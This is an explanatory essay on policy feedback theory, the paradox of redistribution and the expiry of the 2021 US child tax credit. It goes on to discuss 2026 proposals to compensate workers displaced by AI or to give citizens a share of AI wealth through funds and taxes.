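The American political scientist Paul Pierson argued in the 1990s that cutting a welfare programme is a different task from creating one. People who lose a benefit know what they have lost and whom to blame, while the taxpayers who save a few dollars each barely notice. Governments that want to spend less therefore look for cuts that are hard to see, such as letting inflation reduce a benefit's value.

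Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) is the best-known study of the process. In the 1950s older Americans took less part in politics than younger ones, but by the end of the century they took more. Over the same period Social Security, the public pension, grew from a modest benefit into the main income of many retired people. Campbell argued that the pension gave older people the money and free time to be politically active, a reason to pay attention to politics, and a shared interest that organisations could use to recruit them.

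Her most persuasive evidence is that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to take political action over Social Security, because they depended on it more, even though richer people are usually more active in politics. Older people also contacted Congress in greater numbers when politicians proposed cuts in the 1980s. Scholars have since found feedback from many other policies, including Medicaid and grants for veterans' education, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Feedback in the Pandemic* (2023).

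### The paradox of redistribution

If recipients defend a programme, its survival depends partly on who they are. Korpi and Palme (1998) argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* that targeting benefits at the poor can leave them with less than broader programmes would. In their account, the middle class sides with the poor when most people benefit, but sides with the rich to keep the budget small when its taxes fund benefits that only the poor receive.

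Imagine a country of 100 households with one vote each. Thirty are poor and earn $10,000 a year, 40 are in the middle and earn $40,000, and 30 are rich and earn $100,000. Everyone pays the same tax rate, and the table shows what each household gains or loses after tax.

| Scheme | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% tax, shared equally among all | +$3,900 | +$900 | −$5,100 |
| 10% tax, shared among the poor | +$15,333 | −$4,000 | −$10,000 |
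| 1% tax, shared among the poor | +$1,533 | −$400 | −$1,000 |

The second scheme would do the most for the poor, but 70 households lose money and can vote it down. If those 70 will accept a tax of only 1 percent, the budget shrinks so much that each poor household gets less than half of what equal shares would have given it. If they accepted 3 percent, each poor household would gain $4,600, and targeting would give it more than equal shares.

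*Is More for the Poor Less for the Poor?* (Gelbach and Pritchett, 2002) models this problem formally. The standard advice to give the money to those most in need is correct when the budget is fixed, but it can fail when voters decide how large the budget is. *In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady, 2023) describes a very pessimistic simulation in which voters worry about losing their own income, yet still abandon a targeted programme once fewer than two thirds of the population receive it. Many countries have paid means-tested benefits to much smaller groups for decades, so real voters probably care about more than their own chances of receiving them.

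The paradox only partly supports universal basic income, though supporters of the policy sometimes cite it. Korpi and Palme also criticised equal flat payments. A flat sum is usually too small to protect a middle-class standard of living, so better-off people buy private insurance and lose interest in public insurance. The countries that did best in their comparison covered everyone but paid higher benefits to people who had earned more.

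### Later tests

Korpi and Palme's evidence came from 11 rich countries in the mid-1980s. Those that relied more on means tests spent less and reduced inequality less. But Gugushvili and Laenen (2021), in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*, point out that the original study never tested the first two steps of its argument, that the design of benefits shapes alliances between classes and that those alliances shape the size of the budget.

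Support for redistribution tends to be higher in countries with more universal systems, but classes disagree with each other about as much there as elsewhere. Universal systems therefore don't seem to raise support by reducing class disagreement. Gugushvili and Laenen list other possible reasons for the higher support: more people receive something, the programmes seem simpler and harder to abuse, and the public spends less time arguing about who deserves help.

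The link between universal benefits and redistribution has also weakened overall. Lane Kenworthy repeated the analysis with later data and found that the link had disappeared by 2005. Denmark, for example, had moved towards targeting without redistributing less. Ive Marx and colleagues looked at 25 countries in the early 2000s and found either no link or a weak one in the opposite direction. However, Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël classified countries by the rules of their programmes rather than by who received the money, and found that universal systems still spent more and that the higher spending reduced poverty.

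Coady found that in 28 rich countries the paradox held for social insurance, mostly pensions, but found little sign of it for social assistance. This difference may explain the mixed results. People usually cite the paradox as a warning about assistance to the poor, where the evidence for it is weakest.

Comparing countries at a single moment is also a poor test of an argument about how politics develops. *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time* (Garcia-Fuente, 2021) followed 53 countries across five decades. Systems that first focused on the poor, such as those of Ireland and the United Kingdom, grew and redistributed more as they extended benefits to people with higher incomes. In Latin America, where benefits first went to the better-off, they seldom spread to the poor. This supports the idea that a wider group of recipients helps a programme grow, but it also suggests that programmes that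 start with the poor can expand later.

Larger programmes are not necessarily safer from cuts. Pierson found that under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, universal programmes such as unemployment benefits and child payments were cut more deeply than means-tested ones. Cutting universal programmes saved more because they cost more, and voters disliked seeing governments take money from the poor. Kenneth Nelson's study of 18 countries from 1990 to 2002 found that social insurance held up slightly better than means-tested aid, although both fell well behind wages.

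Between 1979 and 2019, US spending on the main targeted entitlements grew more than 40 percent faster per year than spending on the three largest universal ones (The Hamilton Project, 2022). Growth is an imperfect measure of a programme's political strength, because spending can also rise when more people are poor or medical care costs more. Growth rates varied more among programmes within each category than between the two categories, which suggests that other features of a programme matter at least as much as whether it is universal.

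### The American child tax credit of 2021

The expanded child tax credit should have been a good candidate for policy feedback. According to Brookings (2022), families could receive up to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child, with half paid monthly from July to December 2021. Married couples earning up to $150,000 qualified for the full amount, as did parents with no earnings, who had received little or nothing from the previous version.

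Michigan Public reported that the December 2021 payment of the expanded US child tax credit reached 61.2 million children in more than 36 million households. Shams (2023) recounts in *Why This Matters* that advocates hoped so much support would make it politically impossible to end the credit. However, Congress had approved the expansion for only one year, and the extension was part of a much larger spending bill. That bill failed when Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote the party needed, refused to support it. The credit returned to its earlier form, with a maximum of $2,000 per child, and child poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022.

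The payments were popular, but less so than their reach might suggest. Morning Consult's *Who Gets Credit for the Expanded Child Tax Credits?* (2021) reports an October poll in which 50 percent of voters supported the payments and 38 percent opposed them. Only 35 percent wanted to make them permanent, while 52 percent did not. An August survey described in Good Authority's *Most Americans support Biden’s expanded child tax credit, our research finds* may help explain why. In that survey, 85 percent of respondents supported social programmes that help disabled people and 81 percent supported those that help older people, but 63 percent supported those that help families with children. Nearly a third thought that people on government benefits should always have to work.

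Recipients of the child tax credit briefly seemed to reward the party that had paid them. Among voters who said they had received the money, Democrats led by 12 percentage points in late December 2021 and by one point in February 2022. In April, Republicans led by 46 percent to 43, according to Morning Consult's *Congressional Republicans Now Lead Generic Ballot Among Child Tax Credit Recipients* (2022).

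Fewer people changed their minds than these figures suggest. The April poll included only 337 recipients, and the makeup of that group had also changed. Morning Consult's *Gauging the Impact of the Expanded Child Tax Credit’s Expiration* (2022) noted that the share of parents who said they had received payments rose from 60 percent in December to 68 percent in February, mainly among Republicans and independents. Some of the Democrats' lead may have vanished because more Republicans remembered, or admitted, that they had been paid.

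Dandekar, in *Expanded Child Tax Credit Research Summary*, reports the same pattern in a larger set of surveys, based on interviews with more than 7,000 recipients for Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation. Recipients favoured Democrats while the payments lasted but not afterwards. Voters in general trusted Democrats more than Republicans to support parents, by nine points, until they learned that Democrats had let the credit expire. Pierson's theory predicts anger at whoever takes a benefit away, and here voters placed some of the blame on the party that had created it.

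Losing the expanded Child Tax Credit made households more pessimistic about the economy, and the effect was still present two years later. Bastian and Harvey's *When Policy Shapes Perception* (2026) compared households that lost different amounts when the expansion ended. Each $1,000 lost lowered a household's score on a standard index of consumer sentiment by 1.7 points. For a family with three children under six, whose maximum credit fell by $4,800, that implies a drop of about eight points. Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026) adds that affected families also viewed government policy less favourably. Neither source measures how they voted.

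Defenders of policy feedback theory can reply that six monthly payments were too few to create a constituency. The Economic Security Project, which campaigned for the credit, reminds its supporters that Social Security took decades to win Americans' trust. That defence is reasonable, but a temporary scheme needs to build support before its first renewal. Gratitude may even fade as a programme becomes familiar. Rendleman and Yoder found that governors who introduced state versions of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-wage workers, won more votes, but only in the first years.

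### A thousand dollars a month from a charity

The large American trial that found strains between recipients and their partners also tested whether money by itself changes people's politics. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the trial from 2020 to 2023, according to The 19th (2024). Non-profit organisations paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, while the comparison group got $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues report the political results in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*.

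The extra $36,000 did not make people more likely to vote or take part in politics in other ways. The trial was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the voting gap between richer and poorer Americans would predict. Party loyalty, trust in government and support for democracy did not change either, and most opinions on policy stayed the same. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for government aid, which is a reason to doubt that cash recipients will campaign for unconditional cash.

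A few attitudes did shift. Recipients became warmer towards their own and other racial groups, by about two points on a 100-point scale. They also thought better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that people in a better mood may judge everyone more kindly.

The trial tests one part of policy feedback, the effect of extra income, more directly than it tests the whole theory. Recipients had more money, as Campbell's pensioners did, but no election could take it away and no organisation rallied them to defend it. If the payments had come from Congress and a candidate had promised to stop them, recipients might have behaved differently. The result counts against the idea that income alone makes people active citizens, but leaves open whether a threatened public benefit would.

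The result was different in Finland, where the government itself made the payments. For two years from 2017, it gave a basic income to randomly chosen unemployed people. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, found that turnout in municipal elections rose by about three percentage points, and the increase continued in national elections after the payments ended. The basic income was worth about the same as the unemployment benefit it replaced, but recipients did not have to look for work and could keep it if they found a job. They may therefore have responded more to the state's trust in them than to the money.

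Some effects could also take a generation to appear. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, studied families who began receiving regular payments from a Cherokee tribe's casino profits. The money did not change how often parents voted, but children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults.

### Law, money, visibility and organisation

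Popularity and a large number of recipients did not save the child tax credit, so whether a programme lasts probably also depends on what the law says will happen if nobody acts. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the $600 supplement and the expanded child credit all had an expiry date, so their opponents only needed to block a renewal. Social Security has no such date, so its opponents would have to pass a law to end it. Biden's loan plan had a weaker basis than any of these because it relied on executive action. A constitution can offer more protection, but only for what it covers. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund but leaves the dividend to the legislature.

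The source of funding matters too, partly because it changes what people think they are owed. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a payroll tax to pay for Social Security because he believed that workers who had paid it would feel entitled to their pensions, and that no politician could then scrap the programme. Canada's rebate also had its own source of money, but drivers resented that source more than they valued the payment. The child credit had no dedicated tax and had to compete for money with the other measures in a very expensive bill.

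Visibility is supposed to help a payment last, since people cannot defend one they do not notice or credit to the wrong people. This was a problem for the Canadian rebate but not for the child credit, which evidently needed more than visibility to last. In October 2021, 47 percent of American voters said congressional Democrats were responsible for the child credit payments, 38 percent named Biden, and 10 percent named Republicans.

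The largest difference between parents and pensioners may be how well they are organised. In 2022 people who had received the child credit made up almost a fifth of the electorate, and 72 percent of them said losing it had affected their finances at least slightly. But they had no equivalent of AARP, the lobby for older Americans, which has tens of millions of members. Parents also have less free time than retired people and stop qualifying when their children grow up. Workers who received trade aid had unions to speak for them, but the unions cared more about stopping imports.

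### How much fairness explains

Fairness is hard to separate from these other causes. Many people see pensions as fair because recipients have paid in and cannot help growing old, but pensions also tend to have strong legal protection, their own funding and organised defenders. Any of these advantages could explain why they last. Robert Greenstein, a longtime defender of targeted programmes, argued in 1991 that such programmes can survive if they include working families, help groups the public considers deserving, and avoid giving cash to adults who can work. His list fits the CARIN criteria well, but he based it on comparing programmes that differed in many other ways.

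Experiments can isolate how fairness affects people's opinions, but not how it affects whether a programme lasts. SoRelle and Laws showed that people favoured teachers over doctors for loan relief, but they could not show that a programme for teachers would outlast one for doctors. That conclusion would require public opinion to determine what governments spend, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza found that countries with greater support for redistribution spend more on it. Kenworthy repeated their analysis and found no sign that spending within a country follows changes in support.

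Programmes may also come to seem fair because they have lasted. Alaskans were far more willing in 2017 to accept higher income taxes to keep the dividend than they were in 1984, when it was new.

The two versions of the child tax credit are a closer comparison because the same agency paid both to many of the same families. The older version, which gives the full amount only to parents who earn enough, was due to shrink after 2025, but that year Congress made it permanent and raised it to $2,200 per child. The 2021 expansion, which also paid parents without earnings, lasted 12 months. This difference is consistent with voters and legislators wanting recipients to work, but the expansion also cost roughly $100 billion a year more, and a different party controlled Congress when the older credit came up for renewal.

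## Proposals to compensate workers displaced by AI

Most American proposals to compensate people who lose work to AI are draft bills or think-tank plans from 2026. Their supporters disagree about whether the government should pay only people who lose their jobs to AI or anyone who loses a job.

### When the winners could pay the losers

The economic case for compensation is that AI should produce enough extra income to pay for it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models when this is true. It divides workers into three groups. The first, such as translators and customer service staff, do tasks that AI can do instead. The second, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and are also useful elsewhere in the economy. The third, such as doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

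As AI improves, it becomes cheaper to use, and employers will not pay a translator more than AI would cost for the same work. Pay therefore falls even for translators who keep their jobs. Engineers' pay rises faster than total output because other employers must compete with AI companies for them. Doctors' and teachers' pay rises in line with output, so Jackson and Kanik leave both groups out when they calculate taxes.

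A tax on engineers can leave everyone better off, or at least no worse off, if

number of engineers × rise in an engineer's wage > number of translators × fall in a translator's wage

In the model, this condition always holds when AI companies compete with one another. All output goes to workers as wages, so if output rises, the engineers must gain more than the translators lose.

In the simplest version, the two groups are equally large, start on the same wage, and only engineers build AI. Let *A* be AI's productivity relative to the level at which employers first find it worth using. If everyone starts on $50,000, a translator ends up earning $50,000/√*A* and an engineer $50,000 × √*A*. To bring translators back to $50,000, the government has to tax engineers at a rate equal to a translator's shortfall divided by an engineer's wage:

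(50,000 − 50,000/√*A*) / (50,000 × √*A*) = 1/√*A* − 1/*A*

| AI productivity (*A*) | Translator's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax on engineers that restores translators to $50,000 | Tax on engineers that gives both groups the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.25 | $33,333 | $75,000 | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | $16,667 | $150,000 | 22% | 44% |
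| 16 | $12,500 | $200,000 | 19% | 47% |

When AI is four times as productive, a 25 percent tax takes $25,000 from each engineer, which is what each translator has lost. The engineer still has $75,000, 50 percent more than before. As AI becomes more productive than that, the tax rate needed to fully compensate translators falls, because a translator can never lose more than $50,000 while engineers' pay keeps growing.

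The last two columns follow different rules of fairness. Restoring the old wage repays translators' loss but gives them none of the gains. In the bottom row, they would have $50,000 and engineers $162,500 after tax. Translators would have lost nothing compared with their own past, but they would have fallen far behind engineers. Equal shares would prevent this gap, but the tax would have to keep rising as AI improved.

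The model makes compensation look easier than it would be. In the model, people work just as much whatever the tax or subsidy, so redistribution does not reduce output. In practice, an engineer might respond to a high tax by working less. The model also has no unemployment, because translators who lose tasks to AI find other work at lower pay, but a real translator might be out of work for a year first.

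### Taxing profits, wages or data centres

Politicians generally prefer taxing AI companies to taxing engineers. Jackson and Kanik also consider a case in which one company controls the supply of AI and the government taxes its profits. With the settings in the table, those profits would be too small to compensate translators until AI was about 5.9 times as productive as when employers first found it useful.

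The company's profits start small because at first it sells little AI, and at a small margin. The translators' losses grow faster because competition from AI lowers the pay of every translator, including the many not yet replaced. In the early years, the government would therefore also need to tax high earners who benefit from AI. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the answer will involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically.

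In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a tax on AI providers, with a higher rate for AI that large corporations use. It would raise money as soon as companies started replacing workers, even if the providers had yet to make a profit. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, taxes on production reduce output, which leaves less to share.

Casar sees some of that effect as an advantage. Employers pay payroll taxes on a worker but not on the software that replaces one, and a tax on AI would reduce the incentive to automate. But saving jobs partly conflicts with raising money for people who still lose theirs, because the tax raises less when companies use less AI.

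### Possible payment and actual payment

Leibenluft traces the idea that winners could compensate losers back to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who wrote in 1939 that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and repay those who lost income, leaving nobody worse off. Economists have since often counted a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

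By that standard, the third row of the table is an improvement even with no tax. Average pay has risen from $50,000 to $62,500, although half the workers have lost half their income. A translator who lost half her income has no reason to be satisfied just because somebody could have compensated her.

In 1962 the US government promised to help workers hurt by trade, but it approved nobody for that help until late 1969. Leibenluft adds that a failing programme can also do harm, because politicians cited this one as a reason not to adopt trade policies that might have prevented job losses. AI companies or their supporters could likewise use a weak compensation scheme to argue against policies that might prevent job losses from AI.

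Workers may also have less bargaining power over AI than they had over trade. Unions could bargain over tariff cuts because Congress had to approve them. A company can replace its translators with software without a vote in Congress, so nobody has to offer the translators compensation in return for their consent.

### The 2026 proposals

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported in October 2026 that members of Congress had recently introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs, many of them focused on training. The most detailed on payments is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Democrats released in draft on 23 October.

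Most of the bill would help unemployed people regardless of why they lost their jobs. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would set minimum standards for state unemployment benefits, cover more types of workers, and create a jobseeker's allowance for people who still aren't covered, such as gig workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the usual maximum of 26 weeks.

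A second part of the bill, called Transition Wages, would compensate workers based on the cause of their job loss, supporting those displaced by AI while they studied or retrained. Blake describes up to 26 additional weeks of support, and cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. A separate draft would put an excise tax on data centre operators to help fund assistance for workers. It would also end several tax breaks for building data centres.

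If the bill became law, it could reverse which of the two machinists in the trade programme example gets more help. The machinist replaced by an AI system could get Transition Wages, while the one whose firm lost its customers to imports would get only the improved unemployment benefit, because Trade Adjustment Assistance no longer accepts petitions. The bill is unlikely to become law soon, since it would first have to pass a committee that Republicans controlled when Wyden released it.

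Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, financed by the industry, that would support training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. In an endorsement included in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton says that companies profiting from AI "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". Sharpton's argument is about who should pay. It does not by itself require the government to establish which workers AI displaced, because a tax on AI could fund benefits for everyone who is out of work.

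Two other plans would pay only workers who lose their jobs to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes AI Displacement Insurance, which would provide financial support and retraining. The proposal is based on a prediction that companies will keep automating until job losses cause further job losses. *Resilient by Design* proposes AI Adjustment Insurance, which would provide longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If AI caused lasting mass unemployment, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee, since there would be little point in pushing people to look for jobs that no longer existed.

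Other plans do not require deciding whether AI caused a layoff. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a national minimum for unemployment benefits that expands automatically when layoffs rise, along with federal wage insurance. Robert Litan of Brookings has supported wage insurance for years. Brookings (2016) described a version in which laid-off workers who took a lower-paid job would receive a supplement based on how much income they had lost. Litan's more recent *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* works out the details and costs of protecting workers from disruption by AI.

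Many of these plans include retraining, which Jackson and Kanik's model suggests would have limited benefits. Each translator who became an engineer would earn an engineer's wage, but the gap between the two wages would not shrink while employers were still replacing translators with AI. This is because more engineers would make AI cheaper to produce, and cheaper AI would hold down the pay of the remaining translators. Retraining would therefore not raise the pay of a 60-year-old translator who could not make the switch, however many younger colleagues did.

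### Unions as paymasters

Leibenluft notes that people who have already lost their jobs are badly placed to organise. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) is the only one of these proposals that tries to solve this political problem. It suggests that unions and similar organisations run unemployment funds. Workers could direct their payroll contributions to either a state fund or a union fund. The fund they chose would pay benefits, help them find work and connect them with training.

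The plan would give unemployed people a reason to stay in touch with an organisation that could defend their benefits, much as AARP defends pensions. It would also increase union membership, which has fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to a tenth. Hertel-Fernandez openly presents increasing membership as one of the plan's purposes. This could reduce Republican support, and a fund that one party sees as serving the other might not survive a change of government.

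Another risk is that unions would put other goals first, as they did with trade aid. When machines threatened factory jobs 75 years ago, the CIO, then a leading union federation, said it did not want to stop new technology. It imagined a worker replaced by a machine asking, "Yeah! But what am I supposed to use for money?" But the federation also wanted a say in how employers introduced the machines, and a union with that power might prefer saving its members' jobs to managing their unemployment.

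### Proving that AI caused a layoff

A scheme that pays only workers displaced by AI needs a way to identify them. Suppose a company with 20 writers loses a quarter of its orders in the same year that AI makes each writer 25 percent more productive. The company now needs 12 writers and lays off eight, but it is unclear how many of the eight lost their jobs to AI.

If a company goes from 20 writers to 12 because orders fall and it adopts AI, the number of jobs lost to AI depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the fall in orders comes first, the company would have needed 15 writers without AI, so five people lost their jobs to weak demand and three to AI. If AI comes first, 16 writers could have handled the original orders, so four people lost their jobs to AI and four to weak demand. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because each cause changes how many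 jobs the other eliminates.

The trade programme's rule in the 1980s required the named cause to matter at least as much as any other. If Congress reused that rule, the eight writers would qualify under the second calculation but not the first. An investigator would have to decide which change came first, and there may be no answer if a company bought the software in March and lost orders between January and June.

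Trade investigators had import statistics and could ask customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Import statistics don't show whether AI displaced a worker. The best evidence is usually inside the company, which may have reasons to misreport it. An executive might blame AI for layoffs that followed a bad business decision, because that makes the company look modern. If the government charged companies for each worker displaced by AI, the same executive would have a reason to blame weak demand.

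Even economists with national data find it hard to establish whether AI caused job losses, so an official with one company's records is unlikely to do better. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* discusses research from Harvard and Stanford that found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The decline began immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had worked out how to use it, so the general state of the economy may have caused it.

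Senator Mark Warner has proposed a framework for collecting and sharing data on AI and work. His office's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) says that AI is "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs". Blake likewise reported in October that AI had not yet caused major job losses and that the cuts linked to it were mostly in technology companies. Better data could show which occupations are shrinking, but not why a particular person lost their job.

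The government could instead pay everyone who loses a job in an occupation that AI threatens. This would avoid thousands of separate investigations, but officials would have to predict which occupations those would be. About a decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. The Argument points out that radiology has since become more popular than ever, so a subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who did not need it.

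The essay concludes that "we don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and that Congress should repair unemployment insurance. Its evidence that AI has done little damage so far may soon be out of date, but the argument for paying people regardless of why they lost their jobs does not depend on it. If AI eliminated millions of jobs next year, officials who had to decide whether AI caused each loss would have more cases to investigate and even less time for each one.

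### Lower pay and jobs that never appear

Nearly all these proposals help only people who have lost a job. In Jackson and Kanik's model, however, the translators keep working, but AI lowers their wages. The model is a good argument for compensating workers whose wages fall, who would get nothing from most compensation schemes.

| | Payment for AI layoffs only | Unemployment benefit for any layoff | Wage insurance after any layoff |
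|---|---|---|---|
| Translator laid off because of AI and still out of work | Yes, with proof | Yes | Not until she takes a lower-paid job |
| Machinist laid off because of imports and still out of work | No | Yes | Not until he takes a lower-paid job |
| Translator who keeps working for half her old rate | No | Usually no | No |
| Graduate whom nobody hires | No | Usually no | No |

A translator who accepts half her old rate may lose more money than one who is laid off and soon finds another career. A government could base her compensation on how far her income had fallen from previous years, but it would then also pay people who had chosen to work less or had a bad year for other reasons. To exclude them, it would need proof that AI had caused each person's loss.

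The graduate's case is harder because the graduate has no old wage to compare with. When a company stops hiring junior staff, nobody receives a redundancy notice, and the people who would have got those jobs do not know they would have been hired. A reader who commented on The Argument's essay raised this problem, writing that if AI eliminated most work, unemployment insurance would create a permanent underclass based on how each person's last job had ended, and that removing its conditions one by one would turn it into a universal basic income.

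That may be true in the extreme case, but the objection is weaker while most people can still find work. The Argument cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, which found that automation harmed women who were already telephone operators, while later generations went into other occupations without lasting losses. If AI followed that pattern, it would be reasonable to concentrate help on experienced workers. But if it removed entry-level jobs in most professions at once, graduates would have far fewer alternatives than the young women who might once have become operators.

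Many people do not receive the benefits they are already entitled to. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites official figures from 2022 showing that almost 75 percent of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits did not apply. Some were confused about the rules, and others were put off by a complicated process. Requiring applicants to prove that AI had caused their job loss would add to both problems.

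### The $90,000 job and the $30,000 job

Even if officials could identify the cause of every layoff, some people would object to basing payments on the cause. Leibenluft refers to the "perversity" of giving much more to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. A and B, in the example of the four neighbours, are in this position.

Suppose unemployment insurance pays half of former wages for 26 weeks, and people who lost their jobs to AI get another 26 weeks while they retrain. Someone who earned $90,000 a year and lost their job to AI would receive $45,000. Someone who earned $30,000 a year and lost their job for another reason would receive $7,500. The first person gets six times as much because they earned three times as much and their payments last twice as long.

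Treating all causes of job loss alike would remove only the second part of the gap. If both received 26 weeks of payments, A would still get $22,500 and B would get $7,500. Capping payments at $500 a week would narrow the gap in the original example by reducing A's total to $26,000, but that is less than a third of A's old salary. The government has to choose between limiting the gap in dollars and replacing a similar share of each person's income.

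There are good reasons to replace large losses. A family that has lived on $90,000 probably has a mortgage and other commitments it cannot quickly escape. Leibenluft himself argues that losing a job, an income or a position in the community harms people differently from never having had it. Korpi and Palme objected to flat payments because a benefit that offers little to people on middle and higher incomes gives them little reason to support it.

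If AI reduced demand for A's whole profession, A might never earn $90,000 again, while B might find another $30,000 job within a month. The cause could matter here because it makes A's loss large and lasting, but a government can measure that loss without knowing what caused it. Wage insurance that covered half of the difference between old and new pay for a limited time would give A $15,000 a year in a new job worth $60,000. It would pay the same to someone who lost as much because of imports or a change in fashion, and almost nothing to B if B soon found similar work.

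Leibenluft proposes raising the minimum level of support for all displaced workers and adding a supplement for those who face unusual harm. Wyden's bill has roughly this structure, although its supplement is limited to workers displaced by AI. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to unions, calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Both approaches would do more for B than insurance that covers only job losses caused by AI.

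The strongest practical argument for compensating only workers displaced by AI is that helping everyone who loses a job costs more. The extra cost would be smaller if AI became a leading cause of job loss, because most unemployed people would qualify under either rule. The government would then pay to investigate why people lost their jobs, mainly to exclude a minority with the same needs.

### What voters support

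Blake cites an October AP-NORC poll in which nearly 80 percent of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. The question did not specify which workers should receive money or who should pay for it. As with student loan relief, support would probably be lower if the question mentioned a cost.

The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published Hertel-Fernandez's proposal, tested Solidarity Insurance more strictly. With the polling firm Blue Rose Research, it gave voters arguments for and against the plan, and at least half still supported it. That is a respectable result for an unfamiliar idea, though opponents in a campaign would probably make harsher arguments than those in a survey.

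Neither poll shows whether voters would favour one unemployed worker over another because AI caused the first worker's job loss. Chaudoin and Mangini's car plant experiment suggests that voters may be more open to compensation for job losses from AI than they were to compensation for losses from trade, but the researchers asked about help for unemployed people in general.

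## Proposals to give everyone a share of AI wealth

Most plans to compensate displaced workers would give nothing to a graduate whom nobody hires or a translator who keeps working for half her old rate. A universal payment would reach both, and no official would have to decide whether AI had caused their losses. Politicians and AI companies put forward several versions of this idea in 2026. The proposals differ on where the money should come from, who should own the assets that produce it, and whether people should receive cash or shares.

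### Funds, gifts and taxes

OpenAI's plan is the least specific. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open how to finance the fund. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested an annual tax of 2.5 percent of large companies' market value, payable in shares. If a company paid in new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years and about half after 27.

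By July 2026 OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same proportion to a fund modelled on Alaska's. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and points out that the government would then have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

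Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, reports that Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund in October that will hold 5 percent of the company's shares if its stockholders approve. Diamandis calculates that this fund and Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX wealth to American children are together worth about two days of total US pay.

President Donald Trump has said the public could become "a partner" in AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. The term means giving people assets before the profits arrive, so that less redistribution is needed later.

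In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. When public money, infrastructure or data help a company create value, the fund would take a share of the gains in return. For example, some companies planning data centres have received grid connection dates as late as 2033, so an earlier connection is worth a lot to them. Byrne published the idea in August 2026 as his own suggestion, not as government policy.

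Alex Bores, a candidate for the US Congress, has made a campaign proposal for an AI dividend that would insure workers who face losing their jobs to AI, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. As described, it is closer to compensation by cause than to Alaska's dividend, unless job losses would trigger a payment to everyone. It would need a majority in Congress.

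The last option is a universal basic income (UBI) paid from taxes. No country has yet adopted a permanent UBI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him suggesting taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax to pay for it. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres so that the public shares in AI's success.

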